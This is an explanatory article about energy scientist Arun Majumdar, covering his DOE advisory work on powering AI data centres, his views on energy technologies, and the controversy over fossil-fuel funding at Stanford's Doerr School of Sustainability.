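The authors preferred private control partly because federal projects must follow federal rules. Shultz also distrusted governments that back particular firms. Stanford reported that he told a panel there in 2016 that government had "no good track record on being a venture capitalist". By 2024, Majumdar favored a larger role for government. He told Columbia Energy Exchange that it could bring the companies together and add a small amount of money to start the process, provided that the private sector led it and ordinary investors would finance the next plant. He described the mechanism as still to be worked out.

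### The 2020 transition

After Joe Biden won the 2020 election, Majumdar led the team that reviewed DOE, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for the incoming administration. Such teams assess the state of an agency and recommend policies to the president-elect.

He was also a candidate to run DOE. Ferris called him a leading contender that November and noted that he had resigned from at least some of his outside boards, a common sign that someone is under consideration. Former colleagues praised his technical knowledge and his work with Republicans in Congress. When Ferris asked conservatives about him, they mostly criticised Biden's energy and climate plans instead. In December a Bloomberg story, which ThePrint published as *Former Google executive Arun Majumdar is Biden's top candidate for energy secretary*, cited two unnamed people who said the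 transition team had vetted him and he was its advisers' first choice. Biden chose Jennifer Granholm, a former governor of Michigan. Majumdar chaired her advisory board from September 2021 until the administration ended in January 2025.

### What the advisory board said about AI

Under Majumdar, SEAB produced reports on the grid, start-ups from the national laboratories and DOE's work with Native American tribes. In 2024 it also produced three reports on AI. The board had about 20 members, including utility executives and a former federal energy regulator, so its reports are not a record of his personal opinions.

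The best known deals with electricity for data centres. Majumdar said that Granholm had asked how the country could power them and that she considered it a matter of national security. The board consulted data-centre developers, technology suppliers, electricity companies and "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest computing sites.

It found that a single large site now needed between 300 and 1,000 megawatts, and that developers wanted the power faster than local grids could easily supply it. Running constantly, a 1,000-megawatt site would use about as much electricity in a year as 800,000 American homes. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Observations and Recommendations* (2025) groups the board's advice under three headings:

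- On efficiency, DOE should build a test bed the size of a data centre, where researchers from universities, companies and national laboratories could develop ways to train and run AI with less energy.
- On flexibility, DOE should bring utilities and data-centre developers together and help define the services that a large customer could offer the grid, such as using less power when supplies are short.
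- On supply, DOE should first examine the cost, reliability and availability of generation, storage and grid equipment. In the longer term it should help data-centre owners who are willing to commit money to newer technologies, including advanced nuclear, geothermal and long-duration storage.

Another report recommended a new AI organisation within DOE, called "AI for US Competitiveness and Security". The board presented the third report, on using AI to speed up permits for clean energy, in December 2024. The board favoured pilot projects and standardised data, and wanted AI to assist experts without replacing their judgement.

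### What Majumdar himself expects

In the Columbia interview, soon after the board finished its report on data centres, Majumdar said that energy "could be the limiting factor" in the growth of AI, because the electricity industry had never seen demand rise so fast. He also saw an opportunity for technology companies to be the first customers for small nuclear reactors or new kinds of storage, which are expensive until manufacturers have built a few. These companies can afford to pay extra for power because AI is worth so much more than the electricity it consumes.

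He would not predict how much electricity AI will need. He said people underestimate gains in efficiency, and cited a hundredfold cut in the energy Google needed for the same computing job, achieved in two years through better algorithms alone. But he also pointed to the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes a task cheaper and people then do more of it. The paradox is named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

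Which effect wins depends on how strongly use responds. Suppose that every 1% fall in energy per task raises the number of tasks by about η%. A hundredfold gain in efficiency then multiplies total energy use by

100^(η − 1)

Total use falls by 60% if η is 0.8, but rises to two and a half times its original level if η is 1.2. A modest difference in how people respond therefore determines whether demand shrinks or grows, and nobody has a good measurement of η for AI. Majumdar added that much of the work on algorithms is proprietary, so outsiders cannot see how efficiency is changing either. That was his argument for the public test bed.

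He said some of the demand is flexible, because training a model can stop during a power cut and resume from saved data. Training therefore does not need the 99.999% reliability that data centres usually expect, which allows about five minutes without power a year. Users' questions, however, have to be answered at once. He also favoured replacing the wires on existing power lines with ones that carry more current, since permits for this are easier to get than permits for new lines. He cited from memory a Berkeley Lab study that found this could meet about 80% of the growth in demand, and said that even a doubter should accept more than half.

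Jason Bordoff, the host, asked whether relying on natural gas was inevitable for the next two or three years. Majumdar expected a combination of renewables and gas, because the first small reactors would not arrive until 2030 or later. He said the country could either build some gas power now and deal with the carbon later, or see data centres move abroad.

Batteries are still too expensive to replace gas because some of them would rarely be used. Majumdar put the installed cost of lithium-ion storage at about $300 per kilowatt-hour. Spread over 15 years of daily use, that is about 5 cents for each kilowatt-hour delivered, before interest and losses. A battery kept for long windless spells might discharge only 20 times a year, which raises the figure to $1. He therefore estimated that a grid with 60 to 70% renewables needs storage that costs less than $30 per kilowatt-hour, and perhaps $10.

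### The figures since 2024

Demand has grown since the interview. *A Grid New Deal* (Samaras, 2026) presents estimates from the research institute EPRI that data centres now use more than 4 to 5% of American electricity and could use 9 to 17% or more by 2030. That wide range suggests that forecasters have not settled the question Majumdar left open. Duke University slides published by NASEO (2025), the association of state energy officials, attribute up to 44% of the growth in American electricity demand through 2028 to data centres.

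Samaras notes that between 2010 and 2020 the world's internet traffic grew 17-fold while data centres' energy use rose only 10%, so the energy used per unit of traffic fell by about 94%. That trend has since begun to break, and for now use is growing faster than efficiency. E&E News reports in *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* that Google's electricity consumption rose 27% in 2024, although emissions from powering its data centres fell 12%, largely because the American grid had added clean energy.

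Majumdar's warning that power could limit AI has become a common view in the industry. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told a conference in December 2025 that the company had long expected energy to become a bottleneck alongside chips, Fortune (2025) reported. Utility and technology executives at a private meeting in late 2025 agreed that demand was arriving faster than anyone could build lines and power stations, according to *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative. Like Majumdar, they distinguished training from other computing when discussing which data centres could be flexible.

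The executives gave much more attention than Majumdar had to who pays. In the interview, he considered the price of electricity from the perspective of technology companies, for which it is small compared with the value of AI. Households see it differently because they may share the cost of new lines and power stations. The executives concluded that growth would remain politically acceptable only if households and small businesses believed they were protected from unfair costs. Samaras cites 61% support for a moratorium on data centres.

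## What has he done at Stanford, and why is his stance on fossil-fuel companies disputed?

Majumdar joined Stanford as a professor of mechanical engineering in 2014, and by 2016 he was also co-directing the Precourt Institute for Energy, which funds early-stage energy research across the university. According to Stanford University's *Arun Majumdar Named Co-Director of Stanford's Precourt Institute for Energy*, he joined Sally Benson, a professor of energy resources engineering who was already its director. Later Stanford biographies call him a former co-director or a former director. His term probably ended around the start of 2021, since a Stanford Daily interviewer described Yi Cui as six months into the directorship that June.

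### Research at the gigaton scale

At Stanford his research turned to electric grids and to chemical reactions for clean energy. He judges climate technologies by whether they could work at the gigaton scale, meaning billions of tons of carbon dioxide a year. The Stanford Daily's *Who is Arun Majumdar* (2022) reports that he proposed a framework in a 2018 paper for reducing atmospheric carbon dioxide at that scale. The framework relied partly on carbon capture and storage, in which a plant traps its carbon dioxide emissions and buries them.

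He is sceptical of machines that use chemicals to pull carbon dioxide out of the open air, because the gas is so dilute. The least work needed to separate one mole of it is roughly

W = RT ln(1/x)

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and x the fraction of the air that is carbon dioxide, about 0.00042. At room temperature this comes to about 120 kilowatt-hours per ton, and real equipment needs many times more. Majumdar told Columbia Energy Exchange in 2024 that the method will not scale without 1,000 terawatt-hours of carbon-free heat at two cents a kilowatt-hour. He gave no tonnage, but spread over a gigaton that is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, or $20 of heat, per ton. He prefers methods in which crops or the oceans do the collecting.

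He and his co-authors applied the same test to carbon-free hydrogen. Majumdar said that meeting demand only by splitting water with electricity would take an entirely new grid. A rough calculation supports him. The world uses about 100 million tons of hydrogen a year, and splitting water takes about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, so the total would be about 5,000 terawatt-hours, more than the United States generates in a year. The main alternative, making hydrogen from natural gas and burying the carbon dioxide, is also hard to scale up. Majumdar said he had "slowly become a big fan" of hydrogen that forms naturally underground, though he did not call the obstacles to the other two methods insurmountable.

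### A school he helped to design

Majumdar co-chaired the faculty committee whose work led Stanford to create a school of sustainability. The committee also drew up the framework for the school's Sustainability Accelerator, which is meant to put research to use outside the university. Stanford named him dean on 4 May 2022, starting 15 June, and the school opened on 1 September.

The venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Ann gave the school $1.1 billion. *Stanford's New School of Sustainability Is a Gift to Fossil Fuel Companies*, an article in The Nation, called this the largest single donation to climate and sustainability in higher education.

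The school has three parts: departments, institutes and the Accelerator. The departments teach and do basic research, and most of them came from Stanford's old School of Earth, Energy and Environmental Sciences. The Precourt Institute and the Woods Institute for the Environment, which used to report to Stanford's head of research, bring together researchers from across the university to work on practical problems.

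Majumdar explains this arrangement by saying that energy affects water, water affects food, and no single discipline covers them all. He still wants students to learn one field in depth. In 2024 he said the school had 140 faculty members, about half of whom, including him, also belonged to another Stanford school. He said a third institute was on the way.

The school awarded 489 degrees in 2025–26 (336 master's, 85 bachelor's and 68 doctorates), according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Dean tells graduates* (2026). Majumdar was still dean when he addressed those graduates on 13 June 2026.

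Stanford University's *Update on the 2025-26 budget* (2025) announced a $140 million cut in general funds, not counting the medical school, and attributed it to lower federal research support and a higher tax on endowments. Higher Ed Dive (2025) reported that Stanford then laid off 363 staff. Both figures are university-wide and don't show the Doerr School's share.

### How the Accelerator chooses projects

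Majumdar said in 2022 that many university breakthroughs fail outside the laboratory because of cost, financing, supply chains, manufacturing or policy, the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability reported. Staff at the Stanford Sustainability Accelerator therefore start by asking what a solution would need at full scale, then work backwards to find what is missing, according to the Accelerator's *Our approach*.

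They choose broad targets, called "flagship destinations", and then invite Stanford faculty to propose projects. The first target was to help remove billions of tons of greenhouse gases from the air each year by mid-century. In 2024 the Accelerator added five more, including food and electricity, and offered up to $1 million per project, Stanford News (2024) reported. By autumn 2025 it was taking proposals in eight areas.

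Teams also get mentors and outside contacts, and each project is meant to leave Stanford within three years. Under the call for proposals from the Stanford Sustainability Accelerator (2025), talks about more money usually begin six months into the first year, a second year depends on a formal review, and only some teams get a third.

In April 2025, the Accelerator awarded grants to 25 projects on adapting to climate change and monitoring the planet (Stanford News, *Sustainability Accelerator awards grants to 25 projects advancing climate adaptation*, 2025). In July it chose 41 more, involving 67 faculty members from 27 departments (Stanford News, *Sustainability Accelerator selects 41 new projects with rapid scale-up potential*, 2025). A later round gave nearly $5 million to teams from 22 departments (Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability, *All school news*). These awards show wide interest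 on campus but are not evidence that any project has scaled, and the 2025 teams still have time left.

### His case for working with oil companies

The dispute over fossil-fuel money began as soon as Stanford announced Majumdar's appointment. He told The New York Times that the school would work with fossil-fuel companies and accept their donations. He had made the same argument at a June 2020 faculty meeting on divestment, where he called climate change a gigaton-scale problem and said that "to think that we can get there quickly without gigaton-scale industries is unrealistic".

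The physical side of this argument is strong. A gigaton of carbon dioxide, compressed to its density deep underground, fills about 9 billion barrels. Burying that much every year means injecting about 25 million barrels a day, roughly a quarter of the world's oil production by volume. Few industries outside oil and gas have drilled and pumped on that scale.

But this only shows that such companies may be needed to build the solutions. It doesn't show that a university needs their research money, since Stanford could publish its results and let anyone use them. Majumdar (2023) answered in an October letter, *Open letter from Dean Arun Majumdar*, that partnerships are about more than funding, because they help researchers find gaps in knowledge and get results into use.

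He told the Daily in 2022 that Stanford would work with companies that wanted to be part of the solution, but that they had to commit "not just in words, but in action". On industry influence, he said that professors direct their own research and must disclose industry funding.

Steven Chu, his former boss at DOE, defended him. "We're not here to help them find more oil and gas," Chu said, adding that it was a good thing if companies would pay for research into a carbon-free world. But Stanford's own review later found that programmes with fossil-fuel members studied oil and gas exploration and extraction as well as carbon storage and renewable energy.

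### What the critics object to

Critics mainly charge that the money steers research towards subjects the companies like and that Stanford's name improves the companies' image. Yannai Kashtan, a doctoral student in the school, cited a growing body of scholarship on both. Other critics accepted Majumdar's condition for the sake of argument and said the companies did not meet it. His call for "all hands on deck" prompted a 2022 opinion article in The Stanford Daily about whether oil companies were honest deckhands or mutineers. The student-led Coalition for a True School of Sustainability said that, according to research, none of the school's fossil-fuel partners had plans in line with the Paris climate agreement.

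Some of the criticism concerned Majumdar's own ties to industry. While he helped lead Precourt, Shell gave the institute $20 million and became a founding member of its Strategic Energy Alliance, which arranges research partnerships with companies. He also advised Shell's New Energy group, the investment fund Breakthrough Energy Ventures, Envision Energy and First Light Fusion. In May 2022 he sat on the board of Lime Rock New Energy, a private equity firm, with the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz. Most of these roles concerned newer forms of energy rather than oil. The Shell role is more awkward because the company also funded his institute, though the Daily gave no dates that would show whether the role and the funding overlapped.

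When Majumdar was a candidate for energy secretary in December 2020, Greenpeace promised to watch whether his "extensive ties to the fossil fuel industry" held back renewable energy. It did not claim to have found misconduct. Dan Zegart of the Climate Investigations Center went further, calling carbon capture the industry's "chosen 'solution'" because it lets companies keep producing oil and gas.

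Students were the most persistent opponents. In a survey by the Graduate Student Advisory Committee, nearly 60 students in climate-related departments made refusing money from polluting industries their top priority for the new school. The sample was small, and people who feel strongly are more likely to answer surveys. E&E News reported that a broader campaign gathered more than 900 people connected with Stanford.

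Majumdar responded with a listening tour, which had reached about 160 students and postdoctoral researchers by December 2022, the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability (2022) reported. That October, he had hinted that his position might change, according to The Stanford Daily's *Listening tour leaves Doerr open to shift stance on fossil fuel funding* (2022). In a letter a year later, he instead defended academic freedom. He wrote that it settles whether professors can work with a company but not whether they should, and asked colleagues to examine their own choices. He promised that the Accelerator would choose projects and fund their first stage without corporate money.

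### How much money, and on what terms

Companies fund Stanford research mainly in two ways. Under a sponsored research contract, a company pays for a particular project with a budget and work plan. In an industrial affiliates programme, several companies pay membership fees into a common pool, and professors decide how to spend it. The figures below come from The Stanford Daily's *Fossil fuels fund Doerr School of Sustainability research, data shows* (2024).

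| Funding | Period | Total | From fossil-fuel companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored research in departments now in the school | 2011–23 | about $380 million | about $68 million (17.9%) |
| The school's affiliates programmes | Fiscal 2022 | about $9.7 million | about $5.5 million (57%) |

Thirteen of the 14 affiliates programmes had at least one fossil-fuel member in 2022. Kashtan considered the dependence on their fees "eminently solvable" for a university as rich as Stanford, and the arithmetic supports him. If the whole Doerr gift were an endowment paying out 5% a year, it would yield $55 million, ten times what the companies paid in affiliate fees. Programme directors reply that the fees support many foreign graduate students who may have no other source of funds.

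Affiliate fees also fund more research per dollar than contracts. Stanford charges 55% overhead on sponsored research but only 8% on affiliate fees. $1 million from a company therefore funds about $645,000 of research under a contract charged the full overhead, and about $920,000 through an affiliates programme. Stanford justifies the lower rate by saying that many companies and professors share the programme, so no single company can direct it.

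### Does the money change the research?

Stanford set up a committee on the question in December 2022. Brest, Satz and colleagues (2024), in *DRAFT Report of the Committee on Funding for Energy Research and Education*, reviewed studies of energy-policy research and accepted that work funded by fossil-fuel companies tends to be favourable to fossil fuels. This may be because the money changes what researchers conclude, or because companies pick researchers who already agree with them. Either way, industry money would amplify one side of a policy debate. Because the finding concerns policy research, it is a weaker guide to technical work such as battery chemistry.

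The committee replied that if corporate funding biases research, almost all university research is tainted, and that disclosure reduces the problem. This is a reason not to single out oil companies, but it doesn't show that the bias is small.

A Columbia University committee found no conclusive evidence of undue influence at Columbia, in a report published in June (Columbia University, 2026). But fossil-fuel companies had funded only 0.1% of Columbia's sponsored research over five years, according to Columbia News' *Report Upholds Values of Academic Freedom and Recommends Additional Transparency*. The share was more than a hundred times larger in the departments that now make up the Doerr School.

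Representatives of Shell, ExxonMobil and TotalEnergies gave input on the first target of Stanford's Accelerator, greenhouse gas removal, which could let oil companies stay in business longer. This fits the critics' account, but Majumdar had already argued for gigaton-scale removal in his 2018 paper, so Stanford might well have chosen the target without the companies' input.

The safeguards he had pointed to were weaker in practice. Brest and colleagues found that many professors did not know the affiliates rules or believed that nobody enforced them. Many of the programme websites they checked at random lacked required information, such as the faculty director's name. Some programmes also sold "research tokens", which let a company pay for a particular theme.

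Majumdar and David Studdert, Stanford's head of research, appointed a separate group in February 2024 to check the school's programmes. Stanford News (2024) reported that the group found the programmes largely followed the rules, but that some needed to do more to meet the requirement for at least two participating professors and to clarify what their advisory boards did. The school also began publishing what each company pays.

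### What Stanford decided

The committee recommended against a ban in June 2024, citing two principles of academic freedom, and the university's president endorsed its advice. The first principle is that professors may seek money from any source. In 2007 the Faculty Senate had voted 21 to 10 against banning tobacco companies from sponsoring research, partly because oil companies might be next. The second principle forbids "institutional orthodoxy", meaning administrators may not take official positions on public policy, since this could discourage professors from disagreeing.

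The committee considered four grounds for cutting off a company:

- **No credible plan to reduce emissions.** It rejected this ground, because experts disagree about what makes a plan credible and Stanford would have to take a side.
- **Obstructing climate policy.** It doubted that administrators could judge this without taking a political position.
- **Spreading disinformation.** It left this open if someone could develop clear and objective criteria.
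- **Serious harm to Stanford's reputation.** It found nothing in university policy to prevent this.

The first of these decisions undercuts Majumdar's 2022 condition. If the university may not judge whether a company's climate plan is credible, it cannot require commitment "in action". Only individual professors can apply that test, and they may choose not to.

The committee also found that deans have more power than the school had suggested. A Doerr School spokesperson had told the Daily that the university, not the school, decides whether to accept funding, but affiliates programmes need yearly approval from both the dean and the head of research. Brest and colleagues concluded that academic freedom gives absolute protection to sponsored research but not to a company's membership in an affiliates programme. Stanford had already stopped accepting affiliate fees from the Chinese company Huawei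 in 2021 because of national security concerns.

Princeton went further than Stanford and cut ties with 2,371 companies active in thermal coal or tar sands, though only 29 of them had a current or recent financial relationship with the university. Princeton's trustees also considered dropping companies for climate disinformation but decided the standard for doing so was too hard to meet.

The Coalition for a True School of Sustainability compared the recommendations of Stanford's review to a loose band-aid in *Committee releases uninspired report. But this isn't the end*. An opinion article in The Stanford Daily, *Stanford continues to distort and deny the fossil fuel industry's history* (2024), called the review "ahistorical" for passing over documents about what the industry knew in the 1950s. The review acknowledged that the industry had obscured climate science to protect its business,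 but it discussed that history only briefly and did not treat it as grounds for a general ban.

In 2023, three Coalition members and three students whose work was partly supported by fossil-fuel money agreed on joint recommendations, including an enforcement board and an end to funding from companies without credible climate plans. According to a table in Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Committee on Funding for Energy Research and Education updates*, dated 28 August 2025, the university endorsed better enforcement and new research on how companies and countries can reach net-zero emissions, but refused to drop companies for lacking credible plans.

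According to the table, Stanford accepted a law school class's recommendation on companies that obstruct climate policy. The class had published a paper on cutting ties with companies that mislead the public. The table entry includes no test for deciding when a company has misled the public and lists no company that Stanford has dropped, so fossil-fuel companies may still fund research at the school.
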